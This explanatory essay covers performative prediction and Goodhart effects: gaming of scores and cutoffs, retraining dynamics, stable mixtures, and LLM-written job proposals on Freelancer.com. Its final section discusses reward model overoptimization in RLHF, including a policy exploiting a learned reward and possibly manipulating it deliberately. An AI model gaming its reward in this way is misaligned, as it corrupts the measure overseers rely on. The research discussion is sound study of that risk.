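A jump can leave no stable model. The following example, with invented numbers, only illustrates how capability could produce such a jump.

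Suppose that a rule scores people by θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and that each person can add B points to one of the two features. Adding them to xᵢ raises the score by Bθᵢ, so a perfect optimizer always picks the feature with the larger weight. If the weights change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, everyone switches from raising x₁ to raising x₂, and every data point moves a distance of √2 · B. Any change that reverses which weight is larger moves the data just as far, however small the change is, so no finite ε bounds the response.

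Less capable people sometimes pick the wrong feature. A common way to model this is logit choice, in which the share of people who pick x₁ is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−B(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)).

Here τ is the amount of noise in people's choices. When τ is very large, they might as well toss a coin, and as τ approaches zero they become perfect optimizers. The sensitivity follows in three steps:

1. The curve is steepest where the weights are equal. If the difference θ₁ − θ₂ changes by a small amount g, p changes by at most Bg/(4τ).
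2. Each person who switches features moves a distance of √2 · B. The data therefore move by at most √2 · B²g/(4τ).
3. If the pair of weights moves a distance d, the difference between them changes by at most √2 · d.

Putting √2 · d in place of g gives a bound of B²d/(2τ), so

ε = B²/(2τ).

When B = 1 and τ = 1, ε is 0.5. If people can move a feature ten times as far and choose ten times as precisely, so that B = 10 and τ = 0.1, ε is 500. To raise the share of people choosing x₁ from 10% to 90%, the difference between the weights has to change by 4.4 in the first case and by only 0.044 in the second.

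The budget B enters twice because a larger budget makes each switch bigger and also raises the stakes, which makes people choose more reliably. The second effect would disappear if people's errors grew in proportion to the stakes, and ε would then grow only in proportion to B.

To see how this affects retraining, suppose x₁ and x₂ are two tests of the same quality G, each with independent noise of variance 1. Half of the applicants can add B = 10 points to one test, the other half cannot change their scores, and the university subtracts the cohort average from each score. If the gamers raise the first test, the best-fitting rule gives it a weight of 0.02 and the second test a weight of 0.49. The gamers then switch to the second test, and the next refit swaps the weights. Each rule has an error of 0.49 on the data used to fit it and 6.5 once the gamers respond to it.

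The performatively optimal rule gives each test a weight of 0.065. Its error is 0.87 whichever test people game, because they gain the same from both. Retraining never reaches this rule, and half steps no longer solve the problem. With half steps, the two weights keep swapping values, one at 0.33 and the other at 0.18, and the error is 3.2.

Under the equal-weight rule, gamers who are perfect optimizers are indifferent between the tests, and the rule is stable only if they happen to split evenly. With any amount of choice noise they split evenly, so a stable model exists again. But at τ = 0.1, retraining that starts from unequal weights still alternates. An institution that saw its weights swing back and forth therefore could not tell whether the gamers' response jumped or was just very steep.

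Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example in which no stable model exists. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, which are wrong every time, although a constant forecast of ½ would have a squared error of only 0.25. Randomizing among several models is one way to handle such cases.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* argues that jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on cutoffs. Its example is public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

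That jump is between students on either side of the cutoff, and it does not have to make the data jump when the model changes slightly. If students' predictions are spread out, a small change in θ moves only a few of them across the cutoff, so the data change gradually, as with the runners who got injured at different values of θ. The map from θ to the data jumps only when many students have the same prediction, for example because the model uses only a few yes-or-no features.

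### Spikes and gaps at a cutoff

A published cutoff can also distort the data from a single model. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) examines the usual assumption that people know the rule exactly and respond perfectly. Under this assumption, if the rule only accepts or rejects, people either stay where they are or move exactly to the cutoff.

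Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and an applicant with score M has a chance of M/4 of being qualified. Admission raises an applicant's utility by 1, and each point they add to their score lowers it by 1. If the university sets a pass mark of 2, everyone who scores between 1 and 2 raises their score to exactly 2. A quarter of all applicants are then at the pass mark, with nobody between 1 and 2.

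Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no cost function that rises continuously with distance can make perfectly informed, rational people produce a continuous distribution, unless nobody responds. Letting the cost function vary between people doesn't help, because that changes who moves, but they still move to the cutoff. If people respond only approximately, some overshoot and the spike spreads out, but nobody who tries to pass stops just short, so the gap remains.

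Even with the spike, ε is only ½. If the university raises the pass mark by a small amount d, the quarter of applicants at the mark move up by d, and a further d/4 of all applicants give up and drop back by about one point. The average movement across all applicants is therefore d/2, half the change in the pass mark.

With other costs, a spike can occur even when no finite ε exists. In an example from Jagadeesan and colleagues, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and moving from x to x′ costs the difference between their squares. If the pass mark θ is 1, reaching it is just worthwhile for everyone. At a mark of 1.01, 14% of people give up, and at 1.0001, 1.4% do. This share shrinks to zero as θ falls toward 1, so the data do not jump. But it shrinks so slowly that the data's movement per unit of θ has no upper limit.

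### Why a few passive people can upset retraining

Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that stability under this model is fragile. Suppose the university in the pass-mark example counts only wrong decisions (0–1 loss), and a random 10% of applicants never change their scores.

At a pass mark of 2, the applicants in the spike originally scored between 1 and 2, and only 37.5% of them are qualified. The university can reject them all by raising the mark slightly. Next year's applicants move to the new mark, and the university raises it again. If the university raises the mark in steps of 0.01, it climbs to 2.49, by which point almost half of the applicants in the spike are qualified.

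Only applicants who never change their scores remain just below the mark, and most of those between 2 and 2.49 are qualified. The university can admit them by lowering the mark to 2. On the current data this has almost no downside, because all the other applicants from that range are already in the spike. After the university lowers the mark, the applicants adjust and the mark starts to rise again.

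If everyone were strategic, there would be nobody left to admit between 2 and the mark, so a mark of 2.5 would be stable. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in settings like this one, a stable cutoff exists if everyone or nobody is strategic, but not if the population is mixed. As long as some people are passive, however few, retraining keeps returning to the original cutoff.

In the example with 10% passive applicants, ε is only 0.45. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a similar case to show that, under 0–1 loss, a finite ε does not guarantee that a stable model exists. The existence result of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't apply because 0–1 loss is neither continuous nor convex. Raising the mark slightly can change the university's decisions about a quarter of the applicants at once.

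To remove the spikes and gaps, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model. Each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong cutoff, θ + η, where η is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. People who think the cutoff is lower than it is stop just short of it, which fills the gap, and people who think it is higher overshoot or don't try. At least one locally stable cutoff then exists, meaning roughly that the institution cannot reduce its error by adjusting the cutoff slightly. This also holds when some people are passive, as long as the original population's distribution is smooth enough. In simulations, noisy responses also reduced the large swings that retraining produced when agents responded perfectly to the actual cutoff.

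The protection weakens as people become more precise, which means a smaller σ. If the cutoff moves by a distance d, the probability that the data fall in any given range changes by at most d/(2σ). For a shift of 0.1, this limit is 10 percentage points if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.05, it is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out. As σ approaches zero, the spike and the gap return.

Assuming too much capability also does harm, because qualified applicants must spend more to pass. If all applicants respond perfectly, the optimal pass mark in the example is 3. Exactly the applicants who originally scored above 2 then get in, so the decisions are as accurate as they would be without gaming. But a qualified applicant would need to spend 0.56 on average to reach the mark, compared with 0.17 for a mark of 2.

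Jagadeesan and colleagues call this average the social burden. They proved that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, designing for perfect agents produces the highest burden. The class covers people who never spend more than acceptance is worth to them and who never lose out when the cutoff falls. If the university set the cutoff at 3 and nobody adjusted, it would reject everyone with a score between 2 and 3, although 62.5% of them are qualified.

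### Spikes in real scores

The evidence on spikes is mixed. In 2003, lenders commonly required a FICO credit score of 620 for a prime-rate loan, yet Jagadeesan and colleagues note that the distribution of scores from that year looks continuous from 300 to 850. They acknowledge that lenders may have used different cutoffs or additional information, which would blur any spike.

A smooth distribution of scores is weak evidence that people don't game the score. In the gaming model, every extra point brings the same reward. Coached applicants add two points each, and the scores are still smoothly distributed. The FICO data suggest only that few people both knew the cutoff and could move their score just past it.

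Yelp, a review site, rounds restaurants' average ratings to the nearest half star, so a tiny change in the average can change the displayed rating. Restaurants have a financial reason to want a higher displayed rating, since *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* found that one extra star raises revenue by 5–9%. But a 2012 study by Anderson and Magruder, cited by Jagadeesan and colleagues, found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding thresholds.

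Megan Hunter of Boston College reaches a different conclusion in her research on firms' online ratings. She finds more ratings than expected near the rounding thresholds and attributes this to firms working to get above a threshold and stay there. But some of these firms changed their services. If better service led to higher ratings, the extra ratings near the thresholds would partly reflect that improvement.

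The clearest spikes come from New York's high-school exit exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues traced them to local grading, which led to systematic manipulation of scores just below important cutoffs. An earlier version of the paper estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. The spikes disappeared after grading reforms.

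The teachers may have inflated scores to help students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10.

The New York teachers were close to the theory's perfect agents because they knew the cutoff, could see how many points were missing, and could add exactly that number. Students had the same incentive but could only study or guess, and the score distribution became smooth once teachers lost control of the scores. Borrowers are in the students' position. Participants in the Kenyan experiment also responded unevenly, even when they had seen the formula. A program that could test an application against a copy of the rule before submitting it would be closer to the teachers' position.

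### AI tools and the cost of gaming

Language models have made one measure, the tailored job application, much easier to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers bid for short projects and send a written proposal with each bid. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the proposal, and employers could not see who had used it.

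Galdin and Silbert scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job, and measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Proposals averaged 5.2 before language models became available, and those written with a language-model writing tool averaged 11.9. Workers who spent more time on a proposal got higher scores before language models, but among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time got lower scores.

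Before language models, workers with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating once hired. Afterwards, the score no longer predicted this goal at all. Effort still predicted it almost as strongly as before, but the proposal was no longer a sign of effort.

Employers reacted much as the university does when it refits its rule. The weight they gave to each point of the score fell by almost two thirds. Raising the score by one standard deviation had improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by about $26, but after the drop it was worth only about $15. The weight fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, fell further after the site introduced its own tool, and stayed low, with no sign of the alternation that the gaming model predicts for large s². Many separate employers were adjusting at their own pace, which may have the same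 effect as the half steps that stop the cycling.

An AI model graded the proposals and might have favoured text written by AI. Galdin and Silbert checked a small sample and found that the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two readers' scores differed from each other. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found a similar decline on the same site using a much simpler measure, the overlap in keywords between 5.8 million applications and the job posts. After the tool's launch, the association between this overlap and being contacted by the employer fell by 52%.

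People who didn't use the tool also lost out. The association fell by 36% for their applications and by 70% for applications written with the tool. Employers paid more attention to reputation scores, which are harder to fake but favour established workers. The association between reputation and being contacted rose by 22%. OpenAI released GPT-4 one month before the site released its tool, so GPT-4 may have caused some of these changes.

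In the gaming model, a tool that made everyone equally good at gaming would do no harm. The new tool did make people more equal in one respect. Cui and colleagues found that access to it helped workers less if their earlier applications had been well tailored, and *Labor market signals* also reports larger gains for weaker applicants.

In *Labor market signals* (2026), the better letters did not lead to more interview invitations, because the tools mainly improved standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters.

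But making everyone equal does do harm when the measure was useful because some people could score well more easily than others. In a theory the economist Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal that takes effort is informative if better workers can produce it more easily. Galdin and Silbert argue that tailored proposals worked this way. A tool that writes a good proposal for anyone removes this difference, so a good proposal no longer indicates a better worker. In the gaming model, by contrast, the score still contains G however easy gaming becomes.

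The standard deviation of the scores in Galdin and Silbert's data rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so the tool has not made proposals look alike. Some workers who tried it used it for almost every application, and others for very few. This uneven use adds variation that has little to do with quality, much as a larger s² does in the gaming model.

The size of the harm to hiring is less certain. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, but the total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1%. These predictions come from a model fitted to data from before language models, and they assume that the signal disappears completely. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed in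 the first five months after the tool's launch.

Workers who spent longer editing the tool's drafts were also more likely to get an offer, even when Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same worker. So employers may still notice effort that a measure of tailoring misses.

None of these studies measured ε, because they compared behaviour before and after a new tool arrived rather than under different rules. A platform could test whether AI tools raise ε by randomly varying how much its ranking of applicants depends on the written proposal and comparing how strongly workers with and without the tool respond.

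## What can be guaranteed when responses are not smooth

When capable agents make the data respond to θ very steeply or in jumps, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Some guarantees still hold, but most apply to a random choice among several models rather than to a single model.

### Refitting to the latest data or to all of it

In the two-point example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. No forecast is stable, and an institution that keeps refitting to its latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

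The institution does much better if it refits to all the data it has ever collected. Its forecast is then the average of all past outcomes:

| Round | Forecast from latest data | Outcome | Forecast from all past data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |

If the institution uses only the latest data, its squared error is 1 in every round. If it uses all past data, its forecasts approach ½ and the error approaches 0.25, the lowest possible here. It still can't settle on a single forecast. If it always announced ½, the outcome would always be 0, and a forecast of 0 would fit those data perfectly. It has to keep moving between ½ and values just below it, so that about half of the outcomes are 1 and no fixed forecast fits the data as a whole better than ½.

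### Why a single stable model can be hard to find

If the sensitivity ε is finite, a stable model exists under mild conditions, but the institution still has to find it. The difficulty depends on ρ = εβ/γ, the factor from the convergence theorem. If ρ is below 1, plain retraining finds the stable model.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that the problem becomes PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient way to find it. In a typical one, you are given one end of a path through an extremely large network and must find another end, either of that path or of a different one. Another end must exist, but following the path to it could take impractically long. PPAD-complete problems, which include finding a Nash equilibrium of a general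 game, are the hardest in the class, and an efficient method for any of them would yield one for every problem in PPAD.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose that the loss is ½‖θ − z‖² and that the data consist of a single point, z = g(θ). Refitting then gives the model g(θ), so a model is stable if g(θ) = θ. Take any function T for which it is hard to find a point with T(θ) = θ, and let

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

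The stable models are exactly the points that T leaves unchanged. But if λ is small, g is hardly more sensitive than a function that returns θ. For example, if T stretches distances by a factor of up to 10 and λ is 0.01, then ρ is at most 0.99 + 0.10 = 1.09. A small λ also makes it harder to notice that a model is not quite stable, because at λ = 0.01 a model that moves by 0.001 when the institution refits it would move by 0.1 under T.

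How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard therefore depends on how close to stability the institution wants to get. With a tolerance of δ, the problem is hard at a ρ of about 1 + 68δ, or 1.07 for δ = 0.001, even when g is linear and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. If ρ exceeds 1 by much less than 68δ, efficient methods exist.

Anagnostides and colleagues also showed that if a method learns about the data only by deploying models and refitting, the number of deployments it needs may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Unlike the PPAD result, this does not depend on an unproven assumption about computation.

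These are worst cases, and a university choosing a single weight has a much easier task. If the refitted weight varies continuously with the deployed one, a stable weight lies in the direction that refitting moves the deployed weight. The university can therefore halve the range with each deployment, and after ten it will have located a stable weight to within about a thousandth of the original range. For ordinary strategic classification with many parameters, Anagnostides and colleagues leave the question open and suspect that the problem may be easier than in the worst case.

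### A random choice among models

The forecaster who refits to all past data illustrates a general result. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that an institution can get as close as it likes to a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. The institution draws a model at random, deploys it and observes the data. The mixture is stable if

average loss of the drawn model on its own data ≤ average loss of any fixed model θ′ on the same data.

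The gap is the amount by which a mixture misses this condition. To make it small, the institution can use any no-regret algorithm. Regret compares the models that the institution deployed with the best single model in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ), summed over rounds 1 to T.

A no-regret algorithm ensures that this total grows more slowly than T, even if an opponent picks each data point z_t after seeing the model θ_t. A population that responds to the model can do no more harm than such an opponent, so the guarantee still holds. Refitting to all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. The two-point example shows that this is not true of refitting only to the latest data.

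The proof has two steps:

1. Give each of the T deployed models a probability of 1/T. On the data points that the institution collected, their average loss exceeds that of any fixed model by at most Regret_T/T.
2. Stability concerns the distributions D(θ_t), not the particular points drawn from them. But the institution chooses θ_t before it draws z_t. Given everything that has happened so far, the difference between the observed and the expected loss is therefore zero on average. Mathematicians call such a series of differences a martingale difference sequence. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, which average zero however the gambler adapts to earlier results.

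The expected gap is therefore at most Regret_T/T. Neither step uses any property of the distribution map, so the bound holds even if the data distribution changes discontinuously with the model.

The speed depends on the loss. Let G be the steepest slope of the loss and R the greatest distance between two models. For convex losses, gradient descent with shrinking steps has a gap of at most 1.5GR/√T. For strongly convex losses, refitting to all past data has a gap of at most

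G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT).

If G, R and γ are all 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments under the first bound and about 340 under the second. Squared error and logistic loss are not strongly convex at every data point, but a more elaborate algorithm achieves a gap proportional to d · ln T/T for models with d parameters.

The same approach also works in the example with two tests, where perfect optimizers always game whichever test counts for more. Plain retraining gave an error of 6.5. A university that refits to all past applicants finds that each test was gamed about half the time and gives each a weight close to 0.065. Its error approaches 0.87, the same as that of the performatively optimal rule.

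The guarantee assumes that people respond to the model the institution has drawn at random. If the university drew its rule only after applicants had prepared, they would respond to the probability of each rule, and the data could differ from the average of the data each rule would produce on its own.

### The Wisconsin schools

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* uses Wisconsin's public schools as its example of a jump. The schools used a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system estimated each student's chance of graduating on time and assigned the student a low, moderate or high risk category.

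The evidence for a jump in graduation is weaker than that example suggests. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used the risk thresholds to estimate the effect of the label itself. They estimated that assignment to a higher-risk category raised a student's chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. One possible reason is that schools received too little guidance on how to turn a high-risk score into useful help. The state also kept no systematic record of how schools responded.

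The Wisconsin example therefore illustrates how a cutoff could produce a jump, but it is poor evidence that one occurred. The theorem about mixtures holds whether or not it did.

### Getting there with fewer deployments

Hundreds of deployments may be too many for a real institution. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method reaches a gap of δ with roughly d · log(1/δ) deployments. They prove that when δ is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

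The method uses each deployment to rule out a large share of the remaining models. In the two-point example, the institution first deploys ½ and gets a 0. Every forecast above ½ does worse than ½ on these data, so it can ignore them. It then deploys ¼, gets a 1, and can ignore everything below ¼. The next forecasts are 3/8 and 7/16, and the tenth is less than 0.001 below ½. An equal mixture of the tenth forecast and ½ has a gap of about 0.0005. Refitting to all past data would take more than 7,000 deployments to reach a gap that small. With many parameters, each deployment rules out part of the space of models, and a calculation at the end finds the probabilities for the mixture.

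Farina and Perdomo also show that a mixture is unnecessary if the loss meets the usual smoothness and strong-convexity conditions and ρ is at most 1. The institution can then average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single model that is just as close to stable. Averaging fails when the data jump in response to a small change in the model. In the two-point example, the average lies just below ½, so the outcome is always 1 and a forecast of 1 would fit perfectly.

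The loss must still be convex in θ. The paper's counterexample is the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the forecast gets further from the outcome. If the outcome always equals the forecast, every forecast has a loss of 1. Whatever mixture of forecasts the institution uses, either always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would have had a loss of at most ¾ on the same data, so the institution's loss exceeds that of the best fixed forecast by at least ¼. The convexity requirement excludes 0–1 loss and the training losses of most neural networks.

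### Nearly stable and still a bad forecast

A small gap is weak evidence of where the stable models are. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) illustrates this with two possible worlds. In the first, the chance of an event is always slightly above the forecast, and in the second it is slightly below. If the difference is one percentage point and the chance stays between 1% and 99%, the only stable forecast is 99% in the first world and 1% in the second.

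If the institution forecasts 50%, the true chance is 51% in one world and 49% in the other, and the institution would need about 10,000 observations to tell reliably which world it is in. Yet 50% is nearly stable in both worlds, with a gap of 0.0001. The squared error at 50% is 0.25, compared with 0.01 at the stable forecast.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use this example to show what an institution cannot promise about a stable model. They study prediction sets, lists of outcomes that should contain the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. They measure sensitivity by how much the probability of any event can change per unit of change in the model. If it is 1 or more, no method with limited data can guarantee, for every possible map, sets that are valid at the stable model and exclude at least some outcomes. Below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes more data, about four times as much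 at a sensitivity of 0.5 and 100 times as much at 0.9.

Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that meet a strong form of calibration are always stable. The forecaster described earlier, who was almost perfectly calibrated but had the worst possible error, was therefore also using a nearly stable mixture.

### A stable rule that ignores the measure

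In those examples the forecast changes the event itself. In the gaming model, applicants change their scores but not their quality G, so stability might be more informative about how well the university predicts G.

With s² again the variance of gaming ability, the refitting formula implies that the stable weight satisfies

2θ + s²θ³ = 1.

The left-hand side rises steadily from zero, so there is exactly one stable weight for every s². Substituting this equation into the expected squared error, 1 − 2θ + 2θ² + s²θ⁴, leaves just 1 − θ. The correlation between the score M and quality G is √θ. If gaming ability follows a normal distribution, as G and the noise do, the results are:

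| s² | Stable weight θ | Error of the stable rule | Error of the optimal rule | Correlation between M and G | Average G of the top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.62 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

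A stable rule exists however large s² becomes, but in the limit it gives the score no weight. The correlation between the measure and the goal falls to zero, so a rule can be stable even when the Goodhart effect is complete. The same is true of a performatively optimal rule, which does only slightly better than the stable one.

Randomizing doesn't keep the measure accurate. In the example with two tests, if gamers can add 100 points instead of 10, the nearly stable mixture gives each test a weight of about 0.0008 and has an error of 0.998.

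The best reply is that a rule benefits from no longer relying on a ruined measure, because the measure can't then distort its predictions. The university could always set θ = 0 and treat everyone as average, which has an error of 1. A stable rule does at least as well on its own data as any other available rule, and gaming doesn't change G, so the stable rule's error can't exceed 1. A nearly stable mixture has the same bound plus its small gap, even if applicants respond in jumps. Plain retraining has no such guarantee, and at s² = 100 its error averaged about 2.9.

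The protection depends on honest records of G. When teachers copied every test score into the records, the stable rule trusted the score completely.

Even with honest records, the university still has to admit someone. At s² = 10,000, the top 1% by score have an average quality of 0.57, compared with 1.88 before anyone gamed the test. The stable rule correctly predicts this lower quality but does not raise it.

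The university also can't tell from the data at the stable rule what went wrong. At s² = 10,000, they look exactly like data from an ungamed test whose noise has a variance of about 21. The university could add more questions if the problem were noise, but if it were gaming, it would have to change the test or make it count for less. It could find out which by trying a different weight and seeing whether the scores change, but that would mean leaving the stable rule.

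The reply also does not address harm on the way to stability. Suppose s² = 100 and the university starts with the weight of 0.50 that it fitted before anyone gamed the test. If it refits to all past data every year, its error is 6.75 in the first year, then 0.93, 0.87 and 0.84 in the next three. The first year counts for less and less in the average regret as time passes, but the harm to the applicants whom the university wrongly rejected that year remains.

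In Wisconsin, each round would take years, because the early warning system scored students no later than the start of eighth grade, nearly five years before they were due to graduate. During the system's 11 years, the state could have deployed a model, waited for the outcomes and refitted only about twice. The system used more than 40 features, and for a model with 40 parameters and a gap of 0.01, d · log(1/δ) is already about 184.

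The loss may never measure some of the harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk. She objected to the label itself: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

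## AI systems trained against a learned reward

Developers of language models can retrain much faster than a school system, because the measure and the agent that responds to it are both computer programs. They can run several rounds in one experiment. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. A language model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
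2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score R.
3. They train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers with high scores.

The predicted chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

1/(1 + e^(R(y′) − R(y))),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The score is the measure M, and the goal G is the quality that people's choices are supposed to reveal.

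### The reward model as the deployed model

| Performative prediction | Reward-model training |
|---|---|
| Deployed model θ | The reward model |
| People who respond to it | The policy trained against it |
| Induced data D(θ) | The policy's new answers and people's choices between them |
| Loss | The error in predicting those choices |
| Retraining | Fitting a new reward model to the new answers |

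*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares iterated RLHF to performative prediction in an appendix and adds that the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive. Iterated RLHF is exactly repeated risk minimization if the developers restart the policy from the same weights every round, train it for the same number of steps, and fit each reward model only to the latest answers.

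A reward model can exactly match people's choices between a policy's replies even when the replies are bad. Suppose a policy ends up giving every prompt the same useless reply. People choosing between two identical replies pick each one half the time, and every reward model predicts this equally well. The reward model that led to the useless reply is therefore stable.

### How strongly a policy responds

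Developers usually limit how far the policy strays from its initial version. It then maximizes

average score − λ · KL,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy's answers and the initial policy's. If training reaches the optimum, the frequency of each answer is proportional to its initial frequency times e^(R/λ).

Suppose the length x of the initial answers, relative to the usual length, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model is R = θx. The trained policy's lengths then have mean θ/λ and the same variance, so the sensitivity ε is exactly 1/λ. Wolf and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001, which in this example would make ε 10,000 if the policy reached its optimum, but real training stops long before that.

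*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses answer length as an example. Longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, even though in general they are better only up to some length. Suppose quality follows the same curve as the running club's fitness, rising up to x = 2 and then falling. For simplicity, suppose also that people grade each answer's quality directly, the reward model is a straight line fitted to the grades, and λ is ¼.

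| Round | Average length, refitting to latest answers | Average quality | Average length, refitting to all answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 4.0 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The first reward model favours length, so the policy writes answers that are far too long. In the new data, shorter answers are better, so the next policy writes extremely short ones. If the developers refit the reward model to all past answers, the length slowly approaches 1.5, with an average quality of 1.11 out of a possible 1.20. With λ = 1, the policy responds as mildly as the runners did, and even plain retraining converges.

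Applicants differ in how easily they can respond to a model, which dampens swings in the data. When an AI system is trained against a learned reward, one policy writes every answer, so each training step can shift all the answers in the same direction. If the policy finds a better exploit, it may switch to it everywhere at once, and a jump like that leaves the sensitivity bound ε with no finite value.

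### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing a policy harder against a fixed reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimized answers against the trained models and tracked the gold model's score.

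They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of n answers. With d for the square root of KL, and different fitted constants a and b for each method, the gold score was

d(a − b·d) for the best of n answers, and d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

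They also matched the curves to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants. They attributed part of the gap between the two models' scores at small d to regressional Goodhart, which lowers a. With normal noise alone, the gold score would keep rising with the trained model's score, so the later fall requires heavier-tailed errors or another variant. They considered extremal Goodhart the main cause of the fall and represented it by b, which was smaller for larger reward models. They expected causal Goodhart to look like the regressional kind. They left out adversarial Goodhart because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for models that could.

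A distribution map can describe only the point on each curve reached after a fixed number of training steps, because the reward model θ stays the same along the curve while the policy's answers change. One could add the number of steps to θ, but developers could not use the reward model's loss to decide when to stop.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. They cautioned that this result may depend on their training settings.

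"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports evidence against the idea that more capable agents cause larger Goodhart effects. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores. But the experiment compared only two sizes, and it could not include the deliberate manipulation that a stronger policy might attempt.

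### Retraining the reward model

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the constants stay the same, the final gold score is

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Retraining therefore does not reduce the regressional part in a. This agrees with the example of the university's noisy test, where only a better measure helped. The formula also implies that k rounds, each stopped at its best point, improve the gold score k times as much as one round.

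Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment for four rounds, mostly with eight repetitions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a model with 7 billion parameters labelled the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, in place of people.

Retraining helped. In the first round, the gold score became negative once KL passed about 200, whereas after four rounds with a restarted policy it stayed positive. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every method. The constants therefore seem to change from round to round, although Wolf and colleagues did not stop each round at its best point.

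Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of using old data. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which agrees with the theory of stable mixtures, in which refitting to all past data is safer than refitting to the latest. However, most of the benefit seems to come from having more data rather than from mixing old and new. When they drew a sample from all rounds and kept the dataset at its original size, the result was only slightly better than with the latest data alone.

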